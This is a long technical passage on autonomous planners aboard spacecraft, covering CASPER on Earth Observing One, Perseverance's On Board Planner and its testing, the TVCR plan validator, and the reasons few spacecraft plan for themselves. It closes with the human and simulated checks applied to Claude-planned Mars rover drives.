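*Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) lists five spacecraft that have carried planners. Three carried one as a demonstration, including Deep Space 1, which flew the Remote Agent. The other two used a planner for everyday operations. CASPER scheduled the work of Earth Observing One, a NASA imaging satellite, from 2003 to 2017, and the On Board Planner has controlled the Perseverance rover on Mars since October 5, 2023.

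The engineers' accounts of these two missions describe no separate onboard program that checks each whole plan before it runs. The satellite's engineers put layers of simpler checks between the planner and the hardware. The rover's engineers made the planner simple enough to test thoroughly and kept the rover's existing protections.

### The layers beneath CASPER

Earth Observing One was in contact with the ground about eight times a day, for ten minutes at a time. Between contacts, CASPER planned when to take images and send data down. In the workshop that Fox and colleagues organized, Cichy, Chien and colleagues explain that CASPER worked with fairly large activities, such as calibrating an instrument, and passed them to an executive called SCL. SCL expanded each activity into commands, often tens or hundreds. A small program called the bridge passed these to the satellite's original flight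 software, which handled them exactly like commands from Earth.

SCL started an activity only if the conditions it needed held at that moment. It also had rules for correcting some problems, such as an instrument that had been on too long. At the bridge, operators could cut off CASPER and SCL completely. The flight software rejected commands that would endanger the satellite, whatever their source. If the satellite still got into a dangerous state, the flight software ran a stored sequence to make it safe. For example, it would abort a turn that pointed the instruments at the sun. If power ran too low, it would shut down nonessential equipment and turn the satellite to collect as much sunlight as possible.

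The team did not regard the flight software as foolproof, so they wanted the upper layers to stop dangerous commands before it had to. To find out which commands could be dangerous, they asked specialists in each part of the satellite, such as power, navigation and the data recorder, to study what the new software could do and list the ways it could cause harm. For each hazard, the specialists proposed safeguards at four levels. Chien, Cichy and colleagues, in *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, write that the team adopted every safeguard that took a reasonable amount of effort. They give two examples:

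| Level | Instrument left on too long | Instrument exposed to the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operations staff | Look for a turn-off command soon enough after each turn-on command | Verify the satellite's orientation whenever the covers are open |
| CASPER | Plans both commands together, within the time limit | Plans turns only for times when the covers are closed |
| SCL | Turns the instrument off if it exceeds the limit | Refuses to start a turn while the covers are open |
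| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Makes the satellite safe if the covers are open and it points near the sun |

The time limit was 19 minutes for one of the satellite's cameras and 60 for the other.

These safeguards act at different times. A timer can protect an instrument from overheating because overheating takes minutes. Exposure to the sun could do damage much faster, so SCL has to check the covers before the turn begins.

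### Only CASPER looked ahead

CASPER predicted how the satellite's state and resources would change over the whole plan. SCL generally did not make such predictions. It tracked the current state in detail and could enforce the order and spacing of steps within an activity, but it did not predict whether later activities would have enough resources. The flight software also dealt with single commands and the current state.

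The data recorder, for example, could hold 63 files. Suppose it already holds 60, and a bug causes CASPER to plan two recordings that create two files each. SCL tests the limit just before each recording, so it allows the first, which brings the total to 62, and refuses the second, which would bring it to 64. A program that checked the whole plan would find the problem before either recording began.

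In this case the satellite loses only an image. A late refusal could do more harm when the activities draw on a battery. Each activity might pass its own check until the battery was nearly empty, and the flight software would then have to shut down the instruments until people on the ground had worked out what to do.

The operations staff's checks in the table do cover whole sequences. But once CASPER was in control, staff were to check command sequences using data sent down from the satellite, by which time the satellite might already have carried them out.

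The team also generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model, which kept the checks consistent with the model. The generated checks could catch a bug in CASPER's search or a change in the satellite's state since CASPER made the plan, but not an error in the model itself.

Both papers include an example that could be such an error. They describe a calibration as requiring the instrument's cover to be open, but the printed model and the check generated from it both require the cover's status to be "closed". The mistake may be only in the text, since some calibrations need a closed cover. But if the model was wrong, SCL would have enforced the mistake.

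### Testing for safety first

The satellite's team had little time for testing, so they focused on showing that the software would do no harm. Cichy and colleagues considered a missed image unfortunate but tolerable. The team put most of their testing effort into the models, because CASPER and SCL were mature programs that other projects had already used.

Each test covered seven days of operations and took a few hours on average to run. Even with only a normal value and a failure value for every parameter, there would have been over 68 billion combinations, so the team chose three sets of tests instead of trying them all.

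The baseline set followed the expected routine, in which the satellite takes up to five images, sends them to the ground and clears the recorder. The team understood this routine well, so they could easily trace the cause of anything unusual.

The stochastic set varied the parameters at random around their normal values. An eclipse, for instance, normally lasted 30 minutes. The team classed a difference of up to 5 minutes as "off-nominal" and a larger one as extreme. They set the spread so that about 95 percent of values would fall within the off-nominal range, or 25 to 35 minutes for eclipses. They could also shift the distribution to produce more extreme cases.

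The environmental set changed what happened while a plan was running. An activity might not have the result CASPER predicted, or a fault might occur at any moment, whether or not it was related to what the satellite was doing.

Chien and colleagues had also planned tests of single values and pairs of values, like those for the Remote Agent, but the later paper does not list them.

The team's most important check was a separate program called the safety monitor, whose developers knew nothing about CASPER's or SCL's models. The monitor read the commands the software issued and tracked each safety rule with a separate small state machine. It could therefore find errors that the two models shared, as long as the specialists had listed the hazard. This is close to an independent plan checker, but the team used it on the ground, as the Remote Agent team had used theirs.

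The tests ran automatically and covered more than six years of simulated operations in the first six months. Before a new version could fly, it had to complete a simulated year on ordinary workstations, a month on computers with the satellite's operating system and a week on the flight testbeds, all without an identified failure.

The team also planned to introduce the software in stages. First, SCL would run on the satellite, unable to send any commands. Next, the satellite would carry out a plan that CASPER had made on the ground. Then CASPER and SCL would both run on board in "shadow" mode, with the bridge blocking their commands so that staff could inspect the commands. The satellite made its first autonomous science observation in January 2004, and the software worked well enough for NASA to adopt it for normal operations.

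### A planner that never changes its mind

According to Reich and Chien, testing mainly with scenarios would not have been enough for Perseverance. The rover is much more complex than Earth Observing One, conditions vary more on Mars than in orbit, and the duration of a rover's activities is harder to predict. The team made the problem more manageable by keeping the planner's search very simple.

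Operators send the rover a file of up to 100 activities. Each has a priority and a period in which it may start, and may depend on other activities. The planner schedules the activities in order of priority. For each one, it removes from the permitted period any times that would break a limit, such as the peak power or the minimum battery charge, and chooses a suitable time from those that remain. It does not check whether this will make it impossible to fit in an activity it has yet to schedule, and it does not move activities it has already placed.

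This can fail even when a good plan exists. Suppose a one-hour drive may start at any time from 10:00 to 13:00, and a lower-priority one-hour observation must start at 10:00. The rover can't do both at once. If the planner starts the drive at 10:00, it must leave out the observation, although starting the drive at 11:00 would have made room for both. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mission Systems Engineering*, advise operators to expect most activities to start as early as permitted, even when another time would use less energy. An operator who expects this can give the drive a later window.

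In exchange, the team can say how long planning will take. They calculated how the work grows with the number of activities, *n*, and the number of times the rover has to warm up a device before using it, *p*. For a large number of activities, the biggest term simplifies to:

[8 + 128(1 + *p*)³] *n*³

If *p* stays the same, doubling the number of activities makes this term eight times as large. To keep its runs short, the planner limits how many activities it processes at once and holds the rest in a "hopper" until there is room.

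To show that the planner always stops, the team argued that the size of its input limits every part of the calculation. The heating calculation, which used repeated approximation, did not fit this argument well, so they replaced it with a table lookup that takes a fixed amount of time. Reich and Chien class this argument about the design as an informal method. It does not include a machine-checked proof of the flight code.

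A planning run was estimated to take less than 30 seconds, with a firm upper bound of 60. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports that more than 6,500 runs in the first year averaged 6 seconds.

A separate program, the plan controller, runs about once a second and handles small changes in timing. If an activity ends early, the controller can start the next one early, provided the rover is ready. If a motor is still too cold, the controller can extend the heating and delay the drive. When the delay gets too long, it removes the activity from its time slot, and the planner has to find a new slot. The planner needs to do a full run only at set times or after a larger change, such as a failed activity.

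The team rejected some improvements because they would have made testing harder. Time passes while the planner is working, so it must leave the next short stretch of the schedule alone. The team developed a way to predict how long each run would take and adjust this stretch to match, but decided that the benefit did not justify the extra code and testing, so the rover uses a fixed length. *Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists other features that are in the software but switched off, including one for giving an activity a preferred time. They were not useful enough to justify testing them and preparing staff to use them.

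### From requirements to test cases

Parjan and Gaines describe the tests for the planner's first release. The team wrote 154 requirements for the software and grouped the tests into 32 "verification activities", each for a particular capability, such as heating or managing the battery. A table linked each requirement to the tests that provided evidence for it. Reich and Chien later counted 35 verification activities with 182 test cases, and 139 requirements and guidance items that passed, so the two sets of totals probably cover different things.

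The tests ran on four systems, each more realistic and less convenient than the one before:

| Test system | What was real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's flight software | Trying out test cases quickly |
| Workstation Testset | All the flight software | Most of the formal tests |
| Mission System Testbed | The flight software and flight computers | Performance tests and some heating tests |
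| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Rehearsals of whole days |

The Workstation Testset ran at least six times faster than real time, and several people could use it at once. Scripts set up and ran the tests, but engineers still had to find and explain anything unexpected in the results, which they then presented at a review. There were 182 cases, few enough for people to do much of the judging that the Remote Agent team had left to a program.

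Such a small number is easier to defend because the testers didn't have to guess what the rover would do. By the time most of the tests took place, Perseverance had been working on Mars from fixed master sequences for more than a year. The team converted real plans from about 500 sols into plans for the new software, and used recorded temperatures and durations to make the simulations realistic. The Remote Agent team had no comparable record to use in its tests.

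The team had also intended to do Monte Carlo testing, which runs many simulations with randomly chosen values, but dropped it. Reich and Chien write that the real plans had made it unnecessary, though it would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing.

This is reasonable for the rover's ordinary work, but real plans and random tests find different problems. The real plans came from people working within the limits of a master sequence, so they contain few of the combinations that only a flexible planner would produce. They also cover only the faults and temperatures the rover had already encountered. Random tests could have tried other combinations and conditions with little computing time, at least on the faster simulators, but engineers would have had to spend time explaining every odd result.

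### One failed activity, and what follows it

Part of the verification dealt with dependencies between activities. The planner can change when activities happen, so operators need to be sure that, for example, pictures meant to follow a drive are not taken before it.

An activity can require that another has succeeded, or only that it has finished, even if it failed. A looser condition, "finished or not scheduled", is also met if the planner left the other activity out.

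In one test, the engineers gave the planner five activities, A to E. C required A to have succeeded and B to have finished. D required C to have finished or not been scheduled, and E required the same of D. The first schedule contained all five. The test engineer then sent a command that made A fail. The planner correctly removed C from the schedule, and D and E still ran.

Other cases in the set showed that under the stricter condition, where D required C to finish, losing C would have meant losing D too. The team tested the looser arrangement because the people who plan the rover's drives intended to use it. It keeps activities in order without letting one failure cancel everything after it.

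Another test covered mistakes in the file from Earth. Suppose activity B may run only if activity X has not been scheduled, but neither this plan nor the two before it contain an X. The condition is logically true, since a nonexistent activity can't have been scheduled, but the software had to treat it as false. That way, a mistyped number could prevent an activity from running but couldn't allow one to run by accident.

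The whole campaign found 57 anomalies. For each one, the team either corrected the software and repeated the test or gave operators a rule that avoided the problem. Several of the critical anomalies involved heating, which Gaines calls by far the most complicated part of the planner. The heating a motor needs depends on the time of day, two activities may be able to share it, and it may have to continue while the rover's main computer is asleep.

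### What people approve, and what the rover still enforces

People on Earth approve the rover's file of activities, including the limits on when and in what order the activities may run. They cannot approve each schedule the planner makes. In flight, it has run between 5 and 55 times a sol, averaging about 16.

At first, the operations team expected to simulate the many ways a sol could turn out and prevent the bad ones. Hazelrig and colleagues write that the team now simulates the most likely outcome and responds to real problems as they arise. They argue that this is generally enough because the activities' time windows, dependencies and heating needs leave few ways for the sol to turn out.

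The simulation uses the rover's own flight software, and the tool that prepares the schedule on the ground uses the same algorithms as the onboard planner. This makes the prediction realistic, but the prediction will also repeat any error in those algorithms, and a person looking at the result would have to notice that something was wrong. The mission also uses three different power models, which the team had not reconciled by March 2025.

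If a bad schedule does get through, the rover has other defenses. Gaines explains that they are the same ones that protect it from human mistakes:

- The planner doesn't operate any instrument or motor directly. It can only start and stop command sequences that people have written.
- Other flight software checks the constraints on activities and prevents two of them from using the same equipment at once.
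- The planner can't change the communication windows. When it asks the rover to sleep, the request goes to the program that handles such requests from Earth, which checks that the rover won't sleep through a window.
- Fault monitors watch the battery charge, power use and temperatures, among other things. The team added more of them for battery charge and for errors in the plan.

As on Earth Observing One, these mostly deal with individual requests and the rover's current condition. Gaines does not list a program that independently predicts whether the schedule will leave enough charge at the end of the sol. If the planner got that prediction wrong, a fault monitor would respond only after the charge had fallen too low. The rover should survive, but it could lose several sols of work while the team recovered it.

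### Two years of schedules

The team gradually gave the planner more control of Perseverance in three trials between May and July 2023. The first lasted about half an hour and used only dummy activities. In the second, the planner also managed sleep and heating, and in the third it ran a whole sol of real work. In August, staff rehearsed with a rover on Earth. They also agreed on reasons to go back to the master sequence, which they would probably do if heating behaved even slightly oddly.

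Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that by September 25, 2025, Perseverance's planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols, in 10,688 planning runs. The rover had completed 11,864 requested activities and driven 17.4 kilometers. By December, according to Chien (2026), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, the totals had passed 400 plans, 700 sols and 20 kilometers. The mission has returned to the master sequence only when Mars was behind the sun and in special situations such as software updates. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, add that the rover now spends significantly less time idle.

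Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports related to the new system by March 2025, out of 159 for the mission. Six involved activities that failed. Waldram attributes one and a half of these to the planner's software, three and a half to the heating data and one to a process on the ground. The halves are presumably from one failure that had two causes. In one case, the planner did not schedule an activity. In another, the rover rejected a plan that had arrived by an unusual route. The mission lost some work in both cases, but neither put the rover in danger.

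More of these failures came from the data that the planner used than from its code, as one would expect from the Remote Agent's history. Staff prepare the heating data with new scripts and must review the results by hand, which makes mistakes possible.

None of these accounts reports that a schedule harmed the rover. If every planning run had the same independent chance of causing harm, 10,688 harmless runs would imply, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance was below about one in 3,600. But the runs are not independent, because many revise a schedule made an hour earlier. Counting the 384 plans instead raises the limit to about one in 130. Both limits also describe the planner together with the rover's other protections. This is far better evidence than the Remote Agent's few plans could provide, but it would not by itself justify removing those protections.

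### A validator for Beagle 2's successor

A European project came closer to putting a true plan checker on a spacecraft. In *On-board Timeline Validation and Repair*, Fox, Long and colleagues describe a feasibility study that the European Space Agency funded in the mid-2000s. They thought flight computers were too limited for full planning and that mission staff were not ready to give up control. In their design, people would still write the plans on Earth, and the spacecraft would check and repair them.

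The prototype, called TVCR, used the plan checker VAL and a model, with nearly 70 actions, of the lost Beagle 2 lander. When a new plan arrived, TVCR predicted its results from the lander's actual state, including the power from the solar panels and the charge in the battery. While the plan ran, the lander's software contacted TVCR every ten seconds, but TVCR checked the whole plan only after an activity had started, when one was about to end, and during long gaps.

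When TVCR predicted a failure, it waited until the latest time at which it estimated a repair would still be practical. It waited because estimates of power use were usually too high, so a shortage predicted for the afternoon might disappear by noon.

TVCR repaired a plan by removing activities. Staff on Earth had already grouped activities that belonged together into fragments, such as moving an instrument into place, using it and putting it away. TVCR removed the fragment with the failed activity, along with anything that depended on it, and checked the plan again. If the plan still needed too much power, TVCR removed the lowest-priority fragment and repeated this until the plan passed. If two fragments had equal priority, it removed the one that used more resources. This process always ends, though possibly with an empty plan. If even an empty plan failed the check, the lander would have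 to go into safe mode.

TVCR could then fill the time it had freed with "opportunities", extra experiments that staff had prepared in advance. It added them one after another without backtracking, and kept the best plan so far in case it ran out of time. A small special-purpose planner supplied the connecting steps, such as moving the lander's arm.

Fox and colleagues tested the prototype on a plan for examining two rocks. In the first scenario, an instrument had failed before the plan arrived. In the second, it failed during its first use, and in the third, the battery began with too little charge. TVCR repaired the plan each time. Without TVCR, the lander abandoned almost all of the plan in the first scenario.

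On the lander's processor, TVCR would have taken less than 3 seconds to check about two sols of activities and less than 6 to repair them. These times are estimates, because TVCR ran on a workstation connected to a simulated lander. The researchers had not tried to optimize its speed or memory use, and they do not say how much memory it used. An occasional 3-second check would have been acceptable on a lander that did most things slowly.

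The project produced only this ground prototype, and TVCR is not among the flown systems that Reich and Chien list. The Perseverance rover on Mars uses some similar ideas. Its planner can add optional activities when there is power to spare, but the rover did not gain an independent check of the planner's result.

### Where the trust went

On Earth Observing One, engineers relied on the flight software and SCL to prevent the hazards that the specialists had listed. A bug in CASPER's search could waste an image or leave the satellite in safe mode, but the lower layers were meant to stop it from doing damage. This protection depended on the list being complete and the layers not sharing a mistake. The team still had to trust CASPER for anything that required looking ahead, so they tested it heavily on the ground.

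The rover's team trusted the planner with more decisions, including when a machine worth billions of dollars sleeps and how long to heat its motors. Their confidence came from the simplicity of the search, the tests of each capability and the hundreds of real plans. They relied on people for the command sequences and limits in each plan, and on the older flight software to save the rover if the planner made a mistake.

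TVCR would have required much less trust in the person or program that wrote the plan. The lander would have depended instead on VAL, which turned out to have bugs, and on a model of the lander's activities and power supply. As long as VAL checked every repaired plan before the lander ran it, the repair program could have made poor choices without causing the lander to break any limit in that model.

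## Why have so few spacecraft planned for themselves?

Planners have seldom flown, and only two missions have relied on one for everyday work. People usually give four explanations, each partly true but none enough to explain the record on its own: nobody knows how to certify such software, mission managers distrust anything new, flight computers are too slow, or staff on Earth can plan well enough.

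### Five planners since 1999

The dates for the first four planners in this table come from Reich and Chien.

| Planner | Spacecraft | Time in use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | Deep Space 1, a probe sent past an asteroid | 48 hours in 1999 | Demonstration |
| CASPER | Earth Observing One, an imaging satellite | Over 12 years, 2003–2017 | Everyday operations |
| CASPER | IPEX, a very small satellite in Earth orbit | 14 months from 2013 | Demonstration |
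| MEXEC | ASTERIA, a very small space telescope in Earth orbit | September 4–20, 2019 | Demonstration |
| On Board Planner | Perseverance, a Mars rover | Since October 5, 2023 | Everyday operations |

The Remote Agent was meant to be in control for 48 hours, but the deadlock cut that to little more than a day.

The three demonstrations lasted about 15 months in total. Earth Observing One accounts for nearly three-quarters of the flight time in the table, and after its planner stopped in 2017, six years passed before another listed spacecraft used a planner for daily work.

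Reich and Chien work at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA laboratory that runs Perseverance, and all five missions were NASA's. Their list may therefore leave out planners that other space agencies have flown. In February 2025, they expected two more demonstrations that year, both on the Moon: CADRE, a group of small rovers carrying MEXEC, and MoonRanger, a single small rover.

### No agreed way to certify a planner

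In 2005, Brat and Jonsson blamed the rarity of autonomous systems in space partly on reluctance to change and partly on a gap in the technology for certifying their behavior. A planner is useful because it can adapt to circumstances its designers didn't foresee, but they can't test those circumstances in advance. Planners also don't reserve all their memory at startup, a habit that helps keep flight software easy to analyze.

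This was a fair description of the problem, but Earth Observing One was already using CASPER when they wrote. Perseverance's team didn't wait for a new certification method either. They tested the planner and applied the same coding rules, design reviews and automatic code analysis that the mission used for its other flight software.

The work took about seven years. Development began in 2016, formal testing in October 2021, and everyday use two years after that. According to Waldram, one of the project's original goals was to start using the planner within 90 days of landing. That would have been by May 2021, five months before formal testing began.

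The lack of an accepted method made onboard planning slow and expensive, but not impossible. The expense also limited what the planner could do in flight. Perseverance's team left some features switched off, including one that manages data volume and one that lets an activity expand into spare time.

### Flying what has flown before

Brat and Jonsson write that mission managers believe in flying what has already flown successfully. They defend this caution on the grounds that even a cheap Mars mission costs hundreds of millions of dollars and must reach the planet before it can do any science there. NASA spent over $300 million on the Mars Climate Orbiter and the Mars Polar Lander and lost both, although their systems were fairly simple.

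A little arithmetic shows how strong this caution is. Suppose a planner would increase a mission's science by 10 percent but adds a probability *p* of losing the spacecraft at the start. The average amount of science stays the same when

(1 − *p*) × 1.10 = 1

which gives *p* = 0.09. A manager who cared only about the average would accept any added risk below 9 percent. It is hard to imagine anyone taking that bet with a rover that cost billions of dollars and has no replacement.

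More than a decade of successful service on Earth Observing One, a modest satellite, evidently counted for little with managers, though, when the spacecraft was a flagship rover. The satellite's planner, CASPER, did go on to fly on IPEX. But *Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover*, which JPL engineers wrote before Perseverance landed, still describes the rover's planner as an "unprecedented" use of onboard autonomy in a key role on a major mission.

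This reflects a sound technical concern as well as caution. CASPER's record was good evidence about its search program, but a new mission needs a new domain model, and many of the mistakes turn up there.

Managers also introduced planners when there was less to lose. No mission in the table put a planner in charge of an expensive spacecraft from its first day. Earth Observing One had been in orbit since 2000, and Perseverance had been on Mars for over two and a half years. Both had worked well under ordinary commands, and their operators could go back to using them.

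### Slow flight computers

Perseverance's processor runs at 133 megahertz. Reich and Chien estimate that it executes about 133 million instructions a second and that a modern phone has 50 times its computing power. Parjan and Gaines put its speed at 266 million instructions a second. Either speed is very slow, and the planner has to share the processor with the programs that keep the rover safe.

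The planner had to share the computer with other programs, which made its priority hard to set. With a low priority, each run takes longer. The planner must then leave a longer stretch of the schedule unchanged while it works, and time freed by an activity that finishes early may pass before the rover can use it. A high priority can starve the other programs of computing time. The team chose a fairly high priority and made sure the planner ran rarely, by letting the plan controller handle small changes to the plan and limiting how often a run could start.

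The rover's slow processor was also one of the main reasons its planner never backtracks, which has made the schedules somewhat worse than they could be. But slow processors can't explain why so few planners have flown. The Remote Agent flew even though it could take over an hour to produce each plan, and Earth Observing One ran CASPER for over 12 years on a computer launched in 2000.

A faster computer might also change less than expected. It would give a planner time to search more thoroughly, but engineers would then have to test that search. Perseverance's team had already turned down smaller improvements to avoid extra testing.

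### Where people can do the planning

Brat and Jonsson also observe that people can easily control Earth satellites and short lunar missions from the ground, though this takes a large staff. A mission has little reason to fly a planner if operators can do nearly as well without one.

Need does not fully explain which spacecraft carried planners, since three of the five were in Earth orbit. The consequences of failure explain the record better than distance from Earth does. Except for Perseverance, the planners flew on missions where a failure would matter less. IPEX and ASTERIA were tiny satellites, Deep Space 1 was a mission for testing new technology, and Earth Observing One's team could tolerate a missed image.

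Distance alone may also create less need for onboard planning than it seems to. The path and power supply of a probe orbiting Saturn are predictable, so people can write its commands weeks ahead without wasting much. A rover is less predictable, because its wheels may slip and its motors may take longer to warm up than expected.

A planner is therefore most useful on a spacecraft that is both far from Earth and hard to predict, and there have been few of these. NASA has landed only five rovers on Mars, and the first four worked from fixed sequences.

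### Software proposes, people check

The usual compromise is to run the planner on the ground, so that its plans go through people before they reach the spacecraft. NASA did this with MAPGEN, the planner for the two Mars rovers that landed in 2004, five years after Deep Space 1. MAPGEN was built on EUROPA, which Brat and Jonsson describe as a descendant of the Remote Agent's planner.

Scientists and engineers requested a set of activities, and MAPGEN searched for an arrangement that met the constraints. This let the staff compare alternatives, which they had little chance to do when planning by hand, because a change such as replacing a drive with a set of pictures would have meant working out the timing and power again.

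Managers were slow to accept MAPGEN even though people read every plan. Careful testing met the rovers' specific requirements, but Brat and Jonsson thought it clear that the validation process had to improve and that any onboard system would face the same problem.

Other missions have used planning software in similar ways. The *Ice Giants Pre-Decadal Survey Mission Study Report* (2025), on possible missions to Uranus and Neptune, cites ASPEN, which helped plan the Rosetta comet mission, and APGEN, which engineers adapted for a mission to Jupiter's moon Europa. Such tools vary in how much they automate. According to the report, missions use them mainly to calculate geometry and constraints and to find opportunities for science.

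In this arrangement, people check each plan, and they can notice problems that no one thought to write down as constraints. But they are checking a prediction, so they have to allow in advance for conditions turning out worse than expected.

### What the margins cost

The Curiosity study that Parjan and Gaines cite, in which activities used 28 percent less than planned on average, gives an idea of the cost. Suppose, very optimistically, that a planner could fill all of the unused part with more activities of the same kind. Each activity would take 72 percent of its allotment, so the rover could do

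1 / 0.72 = 1.39

times as much, or 39 percent more. That is a ceiling, and the real gain on Perseverance has been much smaller. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a paper's finding that the planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 percent.

An earlier estimate of the gain was similar. Operators can mark some activities as optional, which the rover does only if it has enough time and energy left. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96 percent of the optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 percent to the activities operators had requested outright.

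That figure only roughly measures what the planner contributed. It may be too high, because operators might have fit some of the optional activities into a fixed sequence. But it also leaves out what Chien considers the more valuable benefit, which is that the rover finishes its main work with more charge and needs fewer sols just to recharge. A series of observations that requires a drive, then pictures, then use of the arm can therefore proceed faster.

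The planner also improves the quality of the science. SHERLOC, an instrument on the rover's arm, works best within a certain temperature range. Under fixed sequences, operators allowed so much time for heating that SHERLOC was often warmer than ideal. The planner can start heating later on a warm day, or make the observation sooner if the instrument is ready early.

Why isn't the gain closer to 39 percent? Curiosity's margins may not match Perseverance's, but Waldram also describes several obstacles to using what the planner saves:

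- At first, operators did not let the planner change the order of activities. It could close up the gaps between them, which mostly saved energy for later sols.
- People still prepare each plan with a cautious model of the battery. The model predicts a lower charge than the rover will really have, so they ask for less than it could do.
- The battery can fill up. The rover charges it while asleep, and the planner then keeps the main computer awake to avoid overcharging, which uses up energy the rover had saved by going to sleep early.
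- Some hardware needs fixed arrangements. One heater's switch puts extra load on the arm that handles samples, so the rover has to stay awake across several activities when it would otherwise sleep.

When its battery is full, the rover loses the energy it could otherwise have stored. At an illustrative charging rate of 50 watts, it loses 100 watt-hours in two hours, more than the whole day's work used in the earlier battery example. Operators can reduce the loss by offering more optional activities or letting the battery run lower before it recharges.

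These savings will matter more as the mission ages, because the rover's nuclear power source produces less electricity each year. Waldram's team made this argument when persuading the scientists to accept the change.

The planner has not yet saved people on Earth much work. The mission wanted to prepare each plan in five hours, but by January 2025 the average was 6.5 hours. Staff had prepared 257 plans for 429 sols, or one for every 1.7 sols. The planner schedules activities, but people still have to choose them, write the command sequences and set the limits.

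### Who can afford a planner?

Switching to an onboard planner takes work that has little to do with whether its plans are safe. Perseverance's team had to find a way to do every routine task under the new system. If even one task couldn't be done that way, they would have had to keep the old system running too, with two sets of procedures and a greater risk of commanding errors. More than 150 people took a training course with over ten hours of material. The mission used days off to hold a full rehearsal in the middle of its work on Mars, which Mars missions rarely attempt. For about six months, a specialist in the planner joined the daily shifts.

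Suppose, for illustration, that all of this, including the verification, costs $30 million and that a planner increases any mission's science by 10 percent. If we value the science at what NASA paid for the mission, the increase is worth $200 million for a $2 billion rover but only $5 million for a $50 million satellite. Managers are then most afraid of losing the spacecraft on the missions that can best afford a planner. Cheaper missions can tolerate the risk but gain too little to pay for it.

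This probably explains the small number of self-planning spacecraft better than any single obstacle does. Earth Observing One's team could manage with less testing because CASPER was already a mature program and the satellite's original flight software provided much of the protection. Perseverance's gain was large enough to justify seven years of work, and its operators could return to fixed sequences if the planner performed poorly.

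Brat and Jonsson would put more weight on verification. They could reply that Earth Observing One proves very little, because its team had to show only that the software would do no harm, and that cheaper verification would have lowered costs for everyone. The second point is right, and it also applies to Perseverance's unused features. But if verification had been the only obstacle, more small satellites would probably have copied Earth Observing One during the 12 years its planner was working. IPEX is the only mission on Reich and Chien's list that did.

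The calculation would be different for a spacecraft that could achieve little under control from Earth. Brat and Jonsson give the example of a long exploration of the outer planets' moons, which they consider impossible if people have to direct everything. JPL has been developing planners for such missions. Chien describes a concept for a Europa lander, which engineers tried out on an Alaskan glacier in 2022, and a snake-like robot called EELS, which they tested on a Canadian glacier in 2022 and 2023. Without a planner, the Europa lander could lose most of its science instead of a tenth of it.

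## Does checking outputs work for AI systems that cannot be verified?

Perseverance has driven routes from a planner that nobody knows how to verify. On December 8 and 10, 2025, the rover covered 210 and 246 meters using routes that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote on Earth. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world. Human drivers had planned Mars rovers' routes for the previous 28 years.

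Claude is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers that were adjusted by training, not chosen individually by engineers. Nobody has found anything in Claude that would support a step-by-step proof of the kind that can show a conventional planner is sound, and no specification covers everything people might ask it to write. As with the Remote Agent, tests can cover only a tiny sample of its possible inputs. The team at JPL therefore relied on checking the routes.

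### What the checks on the Mars drives could catch

A route consists of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover starts following new instructions. Human drivers usually place them no more than 100 meters apart. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers also gave Claude information from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-meter segments into a path, criticized and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's markup language.

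The engineers first ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables. NASA JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards. A simulation like this can catch an invalid command or a path that crosses a slope too steep for the rover.

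The number of variables is weak evidence of safety. It seems to be the number of quantities the engineers examined, and they could examine half a million without trying many different conditions. A simulated rover also can't hit a rock that is missing from its map. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, describes an orbital map the team sent to Perseverance that same month, in which each pixel covered 50 centimeters. A rock 30 centimeters wide would be smaller than one pixel.

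The rover's drivers then reviewed the routes and made minor changes. Claude's path ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples at one point, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. They could improve it because they had pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen and which showed the ripples more clearly. On December 10 they also planned the first stretch themselves from the rover's own pictures, according to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*.

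People can misjudge the ground too. Maimone and colleagues describe a 15-to-20-degree slope called Summerland Trail that the team expected to be simple because it looked like ground rovers had crossed before. The soil gave the wheels very little grip, and many drives ended early. A reviewer with the same expectation would have approved a bad route up that slope, no matter who or what had planned it.

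The last check took place on Mars, where Perseverance's navigation software builds a height map from pairs of pictures and steers around obstacles. It could choose paths only inside "keep-in zones" on the map. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows it evaluating several paths at a time on December 10. The rover steered itself between Claude's waypoints, so it could avoid a rock that was invisible from orbit.

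This protection depends on the driving mode. By December 11, 2025, the rover had driven about 75 percent of its total distance in the mode that avoids obstacles and another 23 percent in a mode that follows the path sent from Earth and ignores any hazards in its pictures.

The height map also doesn't show how slippery the ground is. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, note that terrain with a safe shape can still make the wheels slip badly. The rover measures slip as it drives, by comparing the position it calculates from its wheels with the position it calculates from its cameras:

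slip = (distance between the two positions) / (distance according to the wheels)

If the wheels have turned far enough to cover 10 meters and the cameras show 6 meters of progress in the same direction, the slip is 0.4. The drive stops when slip exceeds a set limit. Because the rover is already slipping by then, the limit has to be low enough that it can still get out. On one drive over firm ground, the planners required a successful slip check only once every 20 meters, because the rover is designed to be able to free itself after 20 meters without forward progress. The Spirit rover could not free itself from a sand trap it drove into in 2009.

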